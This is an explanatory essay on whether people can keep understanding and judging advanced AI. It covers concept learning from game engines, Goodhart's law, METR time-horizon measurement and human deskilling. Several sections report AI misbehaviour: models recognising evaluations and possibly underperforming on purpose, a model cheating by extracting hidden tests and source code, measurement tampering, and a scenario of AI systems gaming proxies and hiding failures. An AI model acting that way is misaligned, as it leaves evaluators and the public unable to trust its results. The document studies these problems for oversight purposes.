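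Since 2016, professional Go players have sustained more tension than their predecessors, and their play has moved closer to that of the engines. But tension began rising around 2008, when much weaker programs were starting to play well, so AlphaGo can't be the whole cause. In balanced positions, players' error rates still climb through the late middlegame as fights accumulate, while the engines' rates seem to stay low. People have apparently learned to enter positions that they can't yet handle as well as the engines.

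### New words and interactive lessons

Board games let researchers avoid the problem of language, because a player can show an idea by making a move. Outside games, people usually need a word for the idea. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn, and for human concepts that machines need to learn. A good new word would be general enough to reuse but still precise. Without such a word, the engineers at the flood barrier might have to choose between "damage", which is too vague, and a list of 4,000 activations, which is too long to use in conversation.

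Hewitt and colleagues tested the idea with two new words for language models. One controlled the length of a model's answers and the other produced more varied answers. These tests show that a new word can help people direct a model. But people already understand length and variety, so the tests don't show that a word can teach them a concept that only a machine had learned. Someone learning such a word would also need examples of when it applies, as the grandmasters did.

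*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model itself teach the user. During a conversation, the model estimates what the user understands and adapts its explanations, and the user gradually comes to understand the model better. Schut and colleagues suggest something similar for chess. The grandmasters in their study saw only the continuations that AlphaZero preferred, and could not try a move of their own to see how it would reply. Being able to do so would probably have helped, since a learner's mistakes show what she has misunderstood.

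Kim and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. A conversation may give a less complete account of the model than other methods, and it is poorly suited to dangerous situations if the model might be deceptive. Information about a pupil's beliefs also makes it easier for a model to mislead her. Lessons are hard to evaluate because the pupil's replies affect what the model teaches. One partial solution is to test people afterwards on new cases without the model's help, and to have something else mark the answers. For example, engineers who had learned the AI system's concept could predict which sections of several old barriers would crack, then check whether those sections did. If their predictions were no better than before the lesson, they had gained only a feeling of understanding.

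### Would different minds find the same concepts?

Teaching will be easier if machines mostly arrive at concepts close to human ones. The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI researcher John Wentworth, is that they will. A litre of gas contains a vast number of molecules, but almost everything it does to its surroundings depends on a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Any mind trying to predict the gas with little computation has a reason to find those quantities. The platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024, is a related prediction that as neural networks get better, their internal representations will approach a shared model of the world that produced the data.

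AlphaZero provides some of the cleaner evidence that AI and human concepts converge, because it had no human games to imitate. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's representations. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, says in an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people play in Go during its 40 days of training. It then found variations that people hadn't known, and professionals now study them.

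Human Go players' moves had also been getting closer to those of AI programs before the programs existed. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a replay of 300 years of human games, in which the players' moves matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero more and more often over time. The matches rose steeply after 2017, when people could copy such programs, but copying can't explain the earlier trend.

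Board games are weak evidence that humans and AIs converge on the same concepts in general, because all players share the same rules and goal, which makes convergence more likely. Language models are also weak evidence, because they learn from text that people wrote and would pick up human concepts even if other minds didn't need them.

Hadari and Koberda propose a more direct test in mathematics. Researchers would set up many isolated communities of AI systems with different starting vocabularies, abilities and standards of reasoning, and see which concepts kept reappearing. Hadari and Koberda call these concepts conceptual attractors. If the idea of a group, for example, appeared in hundreds of communities that had never been exposed to it, that would suggest the idea doesn't depend on the peculiarities of human minds. A smaller first experiment would give a few communities the same problems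 about finite networks of points and lines.

Interpreting the results would be difficult. A shared design or leaked training data could make a concept recur, and an unfamiliar community might have a familiar concept in a form that nobody recognised. Hadari and Koberda define a faithful translation between two mathematical languages as one that preserves what follows from what:

Γ ⊢₁ φ if and only if τ(Γ) ⊢₂ τ(φ).

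τ is the translation, Γ is a set of premises, φ is a conclusion, and each ⊢ means "proves" under one community's rules. They point out that failing to find a translation doesn't show that none exists.

### Closed, too large or too many

The opposing view is that some concepts are beyond human minds. The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if the mind's ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that thing. This is plausible because no amount of teaching would get a rat to understand prime numbers. Robin Hanson replied to Vinge that people have general language and goldfish don't. That is a reason to think humans are in a better position than other animals, but it doesn't prove that language lets us understand every concept.

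Hadari and Koberda also allow for closure, the possibility that some concepts are logically consistent with everything a community accepts but its members' minds are too limited to form them, even with unlimited time. People probably couldn't give a clear example, because anyone who could state the concept fully would already have grasped it. The evidence has to be indirect, such as a concept that AI students learn easily but people never learn.

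A single failure to learn a concept is weak evidence that people can't learn it. The grandmasters didn't improve on five of the 13 concepts, but they had only a few examples of each and a fixed amount of time, and the test puzzles may have been harder. Good teaching can make a large difference. After 50 passes through a small set of well-chosen positions, a student version of AlphaZero did as well on a concept as it otherwise would have after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of training. To make a case for closure, researchers would have to vary the examples, the teachers and the notation, allow much more time, and find that people's scores on new cases still didn't improve.

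A concept may also seem unlearnable only because its faithful translation into ordinary English is far too long to use. Suppose a machine defines each of its concepts using ten simpler ones, and its most advanced concept is six layers above ordinary English. Replacing every term with its definition would produce an explanation a million words long. Nobody could hold that in mind, but a student could learn the layers in order, as mathematics students do, and then use a single word for the top concept.

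This works only if the concept has layers. A machine's judgement might instead depend on 5,000 small influences that don't combine into any simpler pattern. A person could understand each influence and still be unable to weigh them all together. She might have to leave the weighing to an instrument and learn what its readings predict.

In most cases, people may only lack the time to learn the concepts. Suppose an AI system finds ten useful concepts a day and an expert needs a week to learn each one. The system produces 3,650 a year and the expert learns about 50. A community could keep up by dividing the work among 73 experts, but each would know less than 2 per cent of the new concepts. Training more experts would help with a shortage of time, but not with a concept that no human can form. The two problems would look the same to an engineer who has to decide about the barrier this week.

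## What can measurement still show when tasks outgrow human judges?

The engineers at the flood barrier may not learn the AI system's concept before the storm, but they could still use an instrument such as a strain gauge, a strip of metal foil glued to the concrete. When the concrete stretches, the foil stretches with it and its electrical resistance rises, so an engineer can read the strain without knowing the reason for the AI system's warning.

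She can trust the gauge because engineers have defined strain exactly, as the change in length per metre of concrete, and know why the reading follows it. They can also check that it still does by putting a known load on the barrier or fitting a second gauge. Measurements of AI systems often lack an exact definition, a known reason for the reading, or a way to check it. Schwettmann says people find it hard to agree even on what counts as sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering its users. A high exam score may reflect ability, or the exam questions may have been in the model's training data. And when nobody can judge the work directly, it is hard to notice when high scores no longer reflect good work.

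### Choosing the best of a thousand

People often measure things to choose between them, and choosing by a measurement makes it less reliable. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. This is now called Goodhart's law.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 designs for a flood barrier and a program scores them. Each score is a proxy for the design's true value:

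M = G + ξ,

where M is the score, G the true value and ξ the error. Suppose also that true values and errors are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, and that true values have a standard deviation of 1. If the errors have a standard deviation of σ, a design with score M has an average true value of M/(1 + σ²). The city builds the design with the highest score.

| Standard deviation of the error | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
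|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 3 | 10.25 | 1.03 |

When measurement errors are as large as the differences between designs, half of the winning design's score is luck, and when they are three times as large, nine-tenths of it is. Choosing with a less accurate instrument produces a worse barrier with a higher score.

Even so, picking by the poor score is better than picking at random, which would give an average value of zero. Searching more designs also helps a little. With a million designs and the larger errors, the winner's score rises to about 15.4 on average, and its true value to about 1.5.

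This changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than on a bell curve. Suppose the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*, so one design in a thousand has an error above 1,000. The largest error among 1,000 designs then has about an even chance of exceeding 1,400. Almost all the true values lie between −3 and 3, so they hardly affect which design wins. The winner's true value averages about zero, as it would if the city had picked a design at random.

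*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes three possibilities. If true values have heavier tails than errors, searching harder remains useful (benign Goodhart). As the errors' tails get heavier, further search becomes useless (weak Goodhart) and then harmful (strong Goodhart). *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the correlation between score and true value fades only slowly with bell-curve errors but can become negative with power-law errors. Harm is especially likely when bad options have the largest errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) works through such a case, in which the highest-scoring options have true values close to zero, the lowest possible.

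People can't easily tell in advance which case they are in. An engineer who has checked 200 ordinary designs knows almost nothing about errors that occur once in 100,000 designs, but a search through millions of designs will find them.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018, one of which is chance error. Optimisation can also push a design beyond the range where the score was reliable, as when a wall gets stronger as it is thickened until it is so heavy that it sinks. Someone may change the reading without changing what it is meant to measure, for example by sealing a damp wall so that it looks sound. Or a contractor may learn where the inspectors drill and use the good concrete there.

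### A society that gets what it measures

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how a whole society could go wrong when its goals are hard to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and see which work. But Bob can't use trial and error to work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because no quick result would show whether he was right. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between goals people can easily measure and goals they can't.

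At first, people in his scenario choose sensible proxies. They judge companies by profit and the police by complaints and how safe citizens say they feel. As AI systems get better at improving these figures, they do so in ways nobody wanted. Companies come to profit mostly by manipulating customers and regulators. The police create a false sense of security, hide their failures and suppress complaints. For a while, people notice such problems and improve the proxies. Eventually that job also becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand it to systems that pursue some other easily measured goal.

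Many citizens sense that something is wrong, but there may be no moment when everyone agrees. People do get richer for a while, and experts can reasonably disagree about whether things are going well. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. In this world, people can still check that complaints to the police have fallen, but they can no longer tell whether the streets are safer.

One objection is that people have long used crude measures and learned to correct them. Auditors check companies' accounts, and statisticians ask households about crimes they never reported to the police. A defender of the scenario can answer that this worked because the people correcting the measures were about as clever as the people gaming them. But AI could help the auditors and statisticians too, if they can tell whether its help is honest.

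Another objection is that many failures are hard to hide. When a car's brakes fail, drivers notice, and the manufacturer recalls the model. This is a good reason to expect that people will still be able to judge products that fail quickly and visibly. It is a weaker reason to expect that they will be able to judge whether children are well educated or citizens well informed, because the harm appears slowly and has many possible causes. Christiano's scenario also assumes that developers fail to build AI systems that try to do what people intend, so it is not a forecast of what happens if they succeed.

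The premise that AI improves faster at what people can measure has held up well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks without automatic checks. There is much less evidence for the last stage of the scenario, in which people can no longer improve the proxies.

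### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of AI ability, partly because anyone can grasp its unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to calculate it:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest it estimates the time.
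3. The AI model attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve to the results, showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer for people. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where P is the chance of success, *t* the time a person needs, *h* the time horizon and β a number that sets how steeply success falls. For a model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1, the chance of success is 80 per cent on half-hour tasks and 20 per cent on eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty. It doesn't mean that the model works alone for two hours, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

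METR's first results, in March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019, and the best model then had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. They are improving at tasks that are hard to score but are still weaker there. In METR's tests, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports.

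### Why longer tasks are harder to measure

To find the limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and these have been running out. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. The new mix of tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent.

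By March, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explained that the interval was wide because the model could already do nearly all the tasks. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. On a more open-ended research task, the model focused on poorly chosen measures of success, a weakness that an automatic score could easily miss.

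METR's new tasks extend the range, but each extension costs more than the last. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than a million dollars. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 270 hours in a year. Someone working 40 hours a week would need almost seven weeks to attempt one task of that length, nearly half the time horizons take to double.

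The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, for example, every horizon doubles but the time between doublings stays the same. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test.

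A larger disagreement is over how well the horizon reflects real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google. For the best models of September 2026, Naam uses another index of AI ability to derive a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent reliability. He estimates that this is 133 times the horizon for OpenAI's own work and 177 times the horizon for Google's, which puts the real-world horizons at about 12 and nine minutes. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when he matches the models being compared.

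Part of the gap may come from the 80 per cent standard. If 15 per cent of the tasks at a company are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, a model has to succeed at 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. But Naam is right that people should not read a horizon as the length of job they can hand over. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. It also found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it.

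When tests can't settle a question, METR has to use other evidence. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model on checkable tasks, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. It based the first judgement mainly on one research task and on what Anthropic disclosed in a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. The information may well be accurate, but outsiders can't check it by repeating the interview, as they could with a test.

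### Models that recognise a test

A test is informative about ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time. People scored 0.92. Since then, researchers reading Claude's activations have found signs that it treats some tasks as tests even when its output doesn't mention this.

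Suppose a model takes a dangerous action in 1 per cent of situations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of 1,000 tests, researchers should see about ten dangerous actions. If it recognises 80 per cent of them, they should see about two, and would underestimate the danger fivefold. If it recognises 99 per cent, only ten tests could reveal the danger, and there is a 90 per cent chance that researchers would see no dangerous action at all. Running more tests of the same kind would narrow the margin of error but would not correct the underestimate.

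A model could also underperform on purpose in a test of ability. In 2025, METR checked for this by having another AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped show that strategic underperformance was unlikely, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Such a review works only while models write down the reasoning that matters.

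More realistic tests should help, and Transluce is building simulated users to make them. Schwettmann adds that researchers need to know how often a test's situation occurs in real use. A model that gives terrible advice in one strange conversation may be safer than one that gives slightly bad advice every day.

### Tampered readings

Models sometimes raise a score without doing the task. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model submitted intermediate solutions with hidden code that revealed a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

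Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, 15 of them by cheating. Its success rate is 60 per cent if the cheating counts as success, 45 per cent if it counts as failure, and 53 per cent if researchers drop those 15 tasks. None of these figures is simply right, because nobody knows how many of the 15 the model could have passed without cheating. Researchers can correct for cheating that automatic checks or human reviewers catch, but a more capable model may also be better at cheating in ways that both miss.

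People usually guard against a faulty instrument by adding others. If three water gauges each give a false "safe" reading 1 per cent of the time, and they fail independently, all three will be wrong together about once in a million readings. This protection disappears if one AI system can alter all three. In measurement tampering, a system changes the measurements instead of achieving the result they stand for, like the thief who tapes a photograph over the vault's camera.

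*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four sets of text examples for studying how to detect faked measurements. Each example comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. When all of them are positive, a detector has to work out whether the outcome occurred or something faked the measurements. It can draw on a model that already predicts the measurements well and may therefore represent the two causes differently. Some techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four sets, but they fell short of the best possible performance. The researchers could score the detectors because they had built the examples themselves and knew the truth in each one.

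### Testing people's understanding

Researchers can also measure how well people understand an AI system, even when its work is too hard for anyone to judge. They can ask people to predict what the system will do in a new case, then run the system to check their predictions.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested how well 3,800 people could predict a model's estimates of New York flat prices and correct its mistakes. Participants who could see how a simple version, with only a few inputs, reached its estimates predicted them better than other participants did. But seeing inside the model made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Predicting a system and catching its errors are therefore different skills, and an examiner has to test both.

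People's ratings of an explanation are a poor substitute for such tests. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether five kinds of explanation helped people predict a model's answers. They found clear benefits in very few cases, and people's ratings did not predict which explanations helped. A company that chose the explanations its customers liked best might be selecting for something almost unrelated to understanding.

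To test whether people can catch errors, examiners can plant some, as OpenAI did with bugs in computer programs. They also have to count false alarms. Suppose 20 of 100 barrier designs contain a planted error. One reviewer rejects 18 of the 20 faulty designs, but also 40 of the 80 sound ones. Another rejects only 14 of the faulty designs, but just 4 of the sound ones. The first catches more errors, but the second is much better at telling faulty designs from sound ones.

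Planted errors can also reveal what experts aren't looking for. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths. One scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average growth, yet 20 of the radiologists didn't report seeing it. Examiners should therefore include some kinds of error that reviewers haven't been told to expect.

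A harder test is whether someone can pass on what she has learned. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked people how well they understood everyday devices and then had them write out how the devices worked. After trying to explain the devices, people rated their understanding lower. An engineer could study an AI system's decisions about 50 barriers and explain them to a colleague who hasn't seen them. The colleague would then predict whether the system would approve or reject each of 20 new barriers. If approval and rejection were equally likely, someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about one time in 50, so a score that high would be good evidence that the explanation contained something useful. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the engineer might understand the system well but explain it badly.

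Even a perfect score would mean only that the engineers could predict what the system would decide. To find out whether its decisions are right, they would still need evidence about the barriers, such as strain gauge readings.

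## Will people keep the skills that judging requires?

A strain gauge is useful to an engineer who knows what readings to expect from sound concrete and can tell when the gauge has come loose. She probably learned this by inspecting many ordinary barriers alongside older colleagues. If AI systems take over the inspections, she will get out of practice, and her successor may never learn. Other tools for judging AI systems' work also depend on people who can do skilled tasks, such as reading the formal statement that a proof checker verifies or answering the last small question in a debate.

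### How people lose a skill without noticing

Programmers are already getting less practice at finding faults. *Programming by Chat* (2026) analyses 11,579 sessions in which developers worked with an AI assistant in their code editor. The developers often reported failures but rarely said what in the code had caused them. Many just wrote something like "still not working" and left the diagnosis to the assistant. They also asked it what the code did and whether it was right. When the same assistant diagnoses, explains and checks the code, nobody independent can catch its mistakes.

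Companies can also automate the simple tasks that beginners learn from. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites an economic model by Ide in which this harms long-term growth, because novices pick up unwritten knowledge by working with experts. The effect can take years to appear. Suppose a country needs 60 engineers who can check a flood barrier unaided, each works for 30 years, and one trainee in three reaches that level. The country must then train six new people a year and find real barriers for them to practise on. If it stops for ten years, it will still have 40 engineers, all experienced, and may not notice a problem.

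Yao (2026) explains in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* why the first signs of losing a skill often look like improvement. Schools receive cleaner essays and hospitals receive more complete discharge summaries. People discover the loss later, when a student can't defend her essay or a clinician can't reconstruct the reasons for a recommendation. The loss may also be hard to measure by comparing marks. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments with AI available than in supervised exams without it. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so the gap doesn't show how much AI affected their learning.

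### Doctors with the AI switched off

Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors using such a system found at least one adenoma in 44.7 per cent of patients, compared with 36.7 per cent for doctors without one.

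Zhou also describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of what happened when the system was off. Four centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards.

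The study was observational, so something other than AI may have changed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, but did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can affect how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, though these are too rare for the study to rule out a large decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill after exposure to AI.

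A larger and longer trial in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

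| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues had expected the less experienced doctors to keep their gains. But after accounting for differences between patients, they found no detectable change in those doctors' skill from before they used AI to afterward.

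The trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one of them only 14.

Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. They cite Troya and colleagues, who found that doctors' eyes travel less far when a system is marking suspicious spots, and a habit like that could wear off. Even a temporary loss would matter if a system in regular use failed.

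A hospital would struggle to notice a loss of this size in any one doctor. If she did 100 unaided examinations before AI was introduced and 100 after, she might find adenomas in 28 patients and then in 22. Chance alone would produce a fall at least that large nearly one time in five.

### Learning something new with AI help

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied people learning a new skill, unlike the Polish doctors, who already had theirs. The participants were 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

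The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, or roughly 50 per cent compared with 65. (Anthropic's summary puts the second figure at 67.) The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, a skill people need to supervise AI-written code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors, compared with one for those with it, and had to work out what had gone wrong. Shen and Tamkin think this probably helped them learn. How people used the assistant may matter just as much. Four people who had it write everything averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, and four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24 per cent. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and resolved their errors themselves averaged 65 per cent, about the same as the group without AI.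 These groups were tiny. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been better learners to begin with.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show what the programmers would remember a year later. None of them needed Trio for a job. Shen and Tamkin did not test whether help from a human colleague would have had the same effect. They expect AI agents, which need less from the user than a chat assistant does, to reduce learning further. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

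### When shared knowledge shrinks

People who stop learning may still decide well if an AI system gives them good advice. Acemoglu and colleagues examine how this affects shared knowledge. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge.

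People who study their own cases also add a little to general knowledge, as a programmer does when she fixes a rare bug and posts the solution online. Almost all the benefit of that addition goes to others, so people in the model ignore it when they decide how hard to study. AI advice covers only the particular case, but that is enough to weaken their reason to study. Meanwhile, general knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

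In simplified notation, the stock of general knowledge changes from one generation to the next as follows:

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *L*) + *d*,

where *X* is the present stock, *X*′ the next generation's stock, *L* what the present generation's learning adds, and *d* how much the world changes in between. If *d* is 0.1, a stock of 5 stays at 5 as long as each generation adds 5. If AI advice halves what they add, the next generation has a stock of about 4.3, and the stock eventually settles near 3.9 if learning falls no further. But in the model it does fall further, because people with less general knowledge gain less from studying their own cases.

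Where the decline stops depends on how sharply people cut their effort when learning pays less. Economists call this the elasticity of effort. With an elasticity of 4, halving the reward for extra effort cuts effort to a sixteenth. The model has three possible outcomes:

- If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge shrinks as AI advice gets more accurate, but it settles above zero.
- If the elasticity is above 4 and AI accuracy is below a certain threshold, a community that starts with enough general knowledge keeps most of it, while one that starts with too little loses it all.
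- If the elasticity is above 4 and AI accuracy is past the threshold, general knowledge disappears wherever the community starts. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse.

Nobody has measured this elasticity, as *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out in a critique of the model. An elasticity as high as 4 seems unlikely in a profession with compulsory training. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) explains that in such professions AI would erode shared knowledge without eliminating it. Erosion is more plausible than collapse because it doesn't require such a high elasticity.

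The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is hard to accept now that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension, where some general knowledge remains even after a collapse. Their main conclusions still hold unless AI-generated data can fully replace human learning. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that generations in the model don't overlap, so it has no older people to teach the younger ones.

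Some evidence fits the model. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25 per cent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The decline doesn't necessarily mean that programmers know less.

In the model, very accurate advice can leave people worse off in the long run than moderately accurate advice. Stone Center therefore describes a moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this policy politically infeasible, and it would be hard to explain to a patient why her medical advice was deliberately worse than it could be. Better ways of pooling what people learn are easier to defend because they always help in the model.

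### Skills gained and skills exchanged

AI can also make people more skilled. Professional Go players improved after they began to train with superhuman programs. They still had to play their matches unaided, which gave them a reason to learn and a regular test of what they had learned.

In medicine, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI detection later performed better than those who learned without it. The study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the result. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after AI arrived and found that their unaided detection rates did not fall. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors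 may improve over three years for reasons other than AI. They also note that in Okumura's study the doctors who already found the most adenomas learned faster, while the others showed no significant change.

Many older technologies made a skill unnecessary without doing much harm. Yao points out that most people no longer navigate by the stars or calculate with logarithm tables. Shen and Tamkin note that accounting software let people spend less time on arithmetic and more on finding better tax strategies. Part of the old skill often remains useful for spotting errors. A nurse who leaves the arithmetic to a computer should still notice if a small child's dose comes out larger than the father's.

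But the accountants had harder work to move on to because the software did only the arithmetic. If an AI system also chooses the tax strategy, their remaining job is to check its choice, which they would normally have learned to do by choosing strategies themselves.

### Reasons to keep a skill on purpose

If people keep their skills only because AI systems make mistakes, they have less reason to keep them as the systems improve. Yao therefore imagines an AI system that performs any task perfectly once someone gives it a goal. People would still have to decide which goals are worth pursuing, and someone would have to answer for the results. Yao uses the term "capacity dissolution" for cases where the work continues but people can no longer explain, challenge or repair it.

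Suppose a council's AI system applies the rules for housing support without error. An applicant asks why the rules count her brother's income, and the clerk can only repeat the decision. The councillors can't answer either, because the system drafted the rule and they approved it without discussion. This is different from an ordinary loss of skill, because programmers may still be able to rebuild the whole system, but nobody who has to answer to the applicant can tell her why the rule is fair or how to change it.

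Hadari and Koberda argue for "intergenerational epistemic stewardship", which means keeping human mathematical traditions alive for the sake of later generations, along with opportunities to take part in them, even if mathematics can advance without people. They cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi's view that people understand much that they can't put into words. If he is right, a generation that stopped doing mathematics would leave its successors the theorems but only part of the understanding. This argument would hold even if AI never made a mistake, though it doesn't establish how many mathematicians are enough.

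Yao accepts that the upkeep of skills could become an excuse for preserving old routines, many of which were inefficient or kept people out. For example, making students do every step unaided can penalise those who have a disability or are writing in a second language. Yao argues that institutions should keep a practice if it gives people a real chance to exercise an ability that matters, and otherwise let AI remove the burden. Before introducing a system, they should ask what people will stop learning if it works, though the answer may be a skill nobody needs.

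That rule is sensible, but it can be hard to know in advance what a routine teaches. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers may have learned to find faults by working through error messages, a task that looks like a waste of time and that a manager could easily have chosen to automate first.

### Drills and unaided practice

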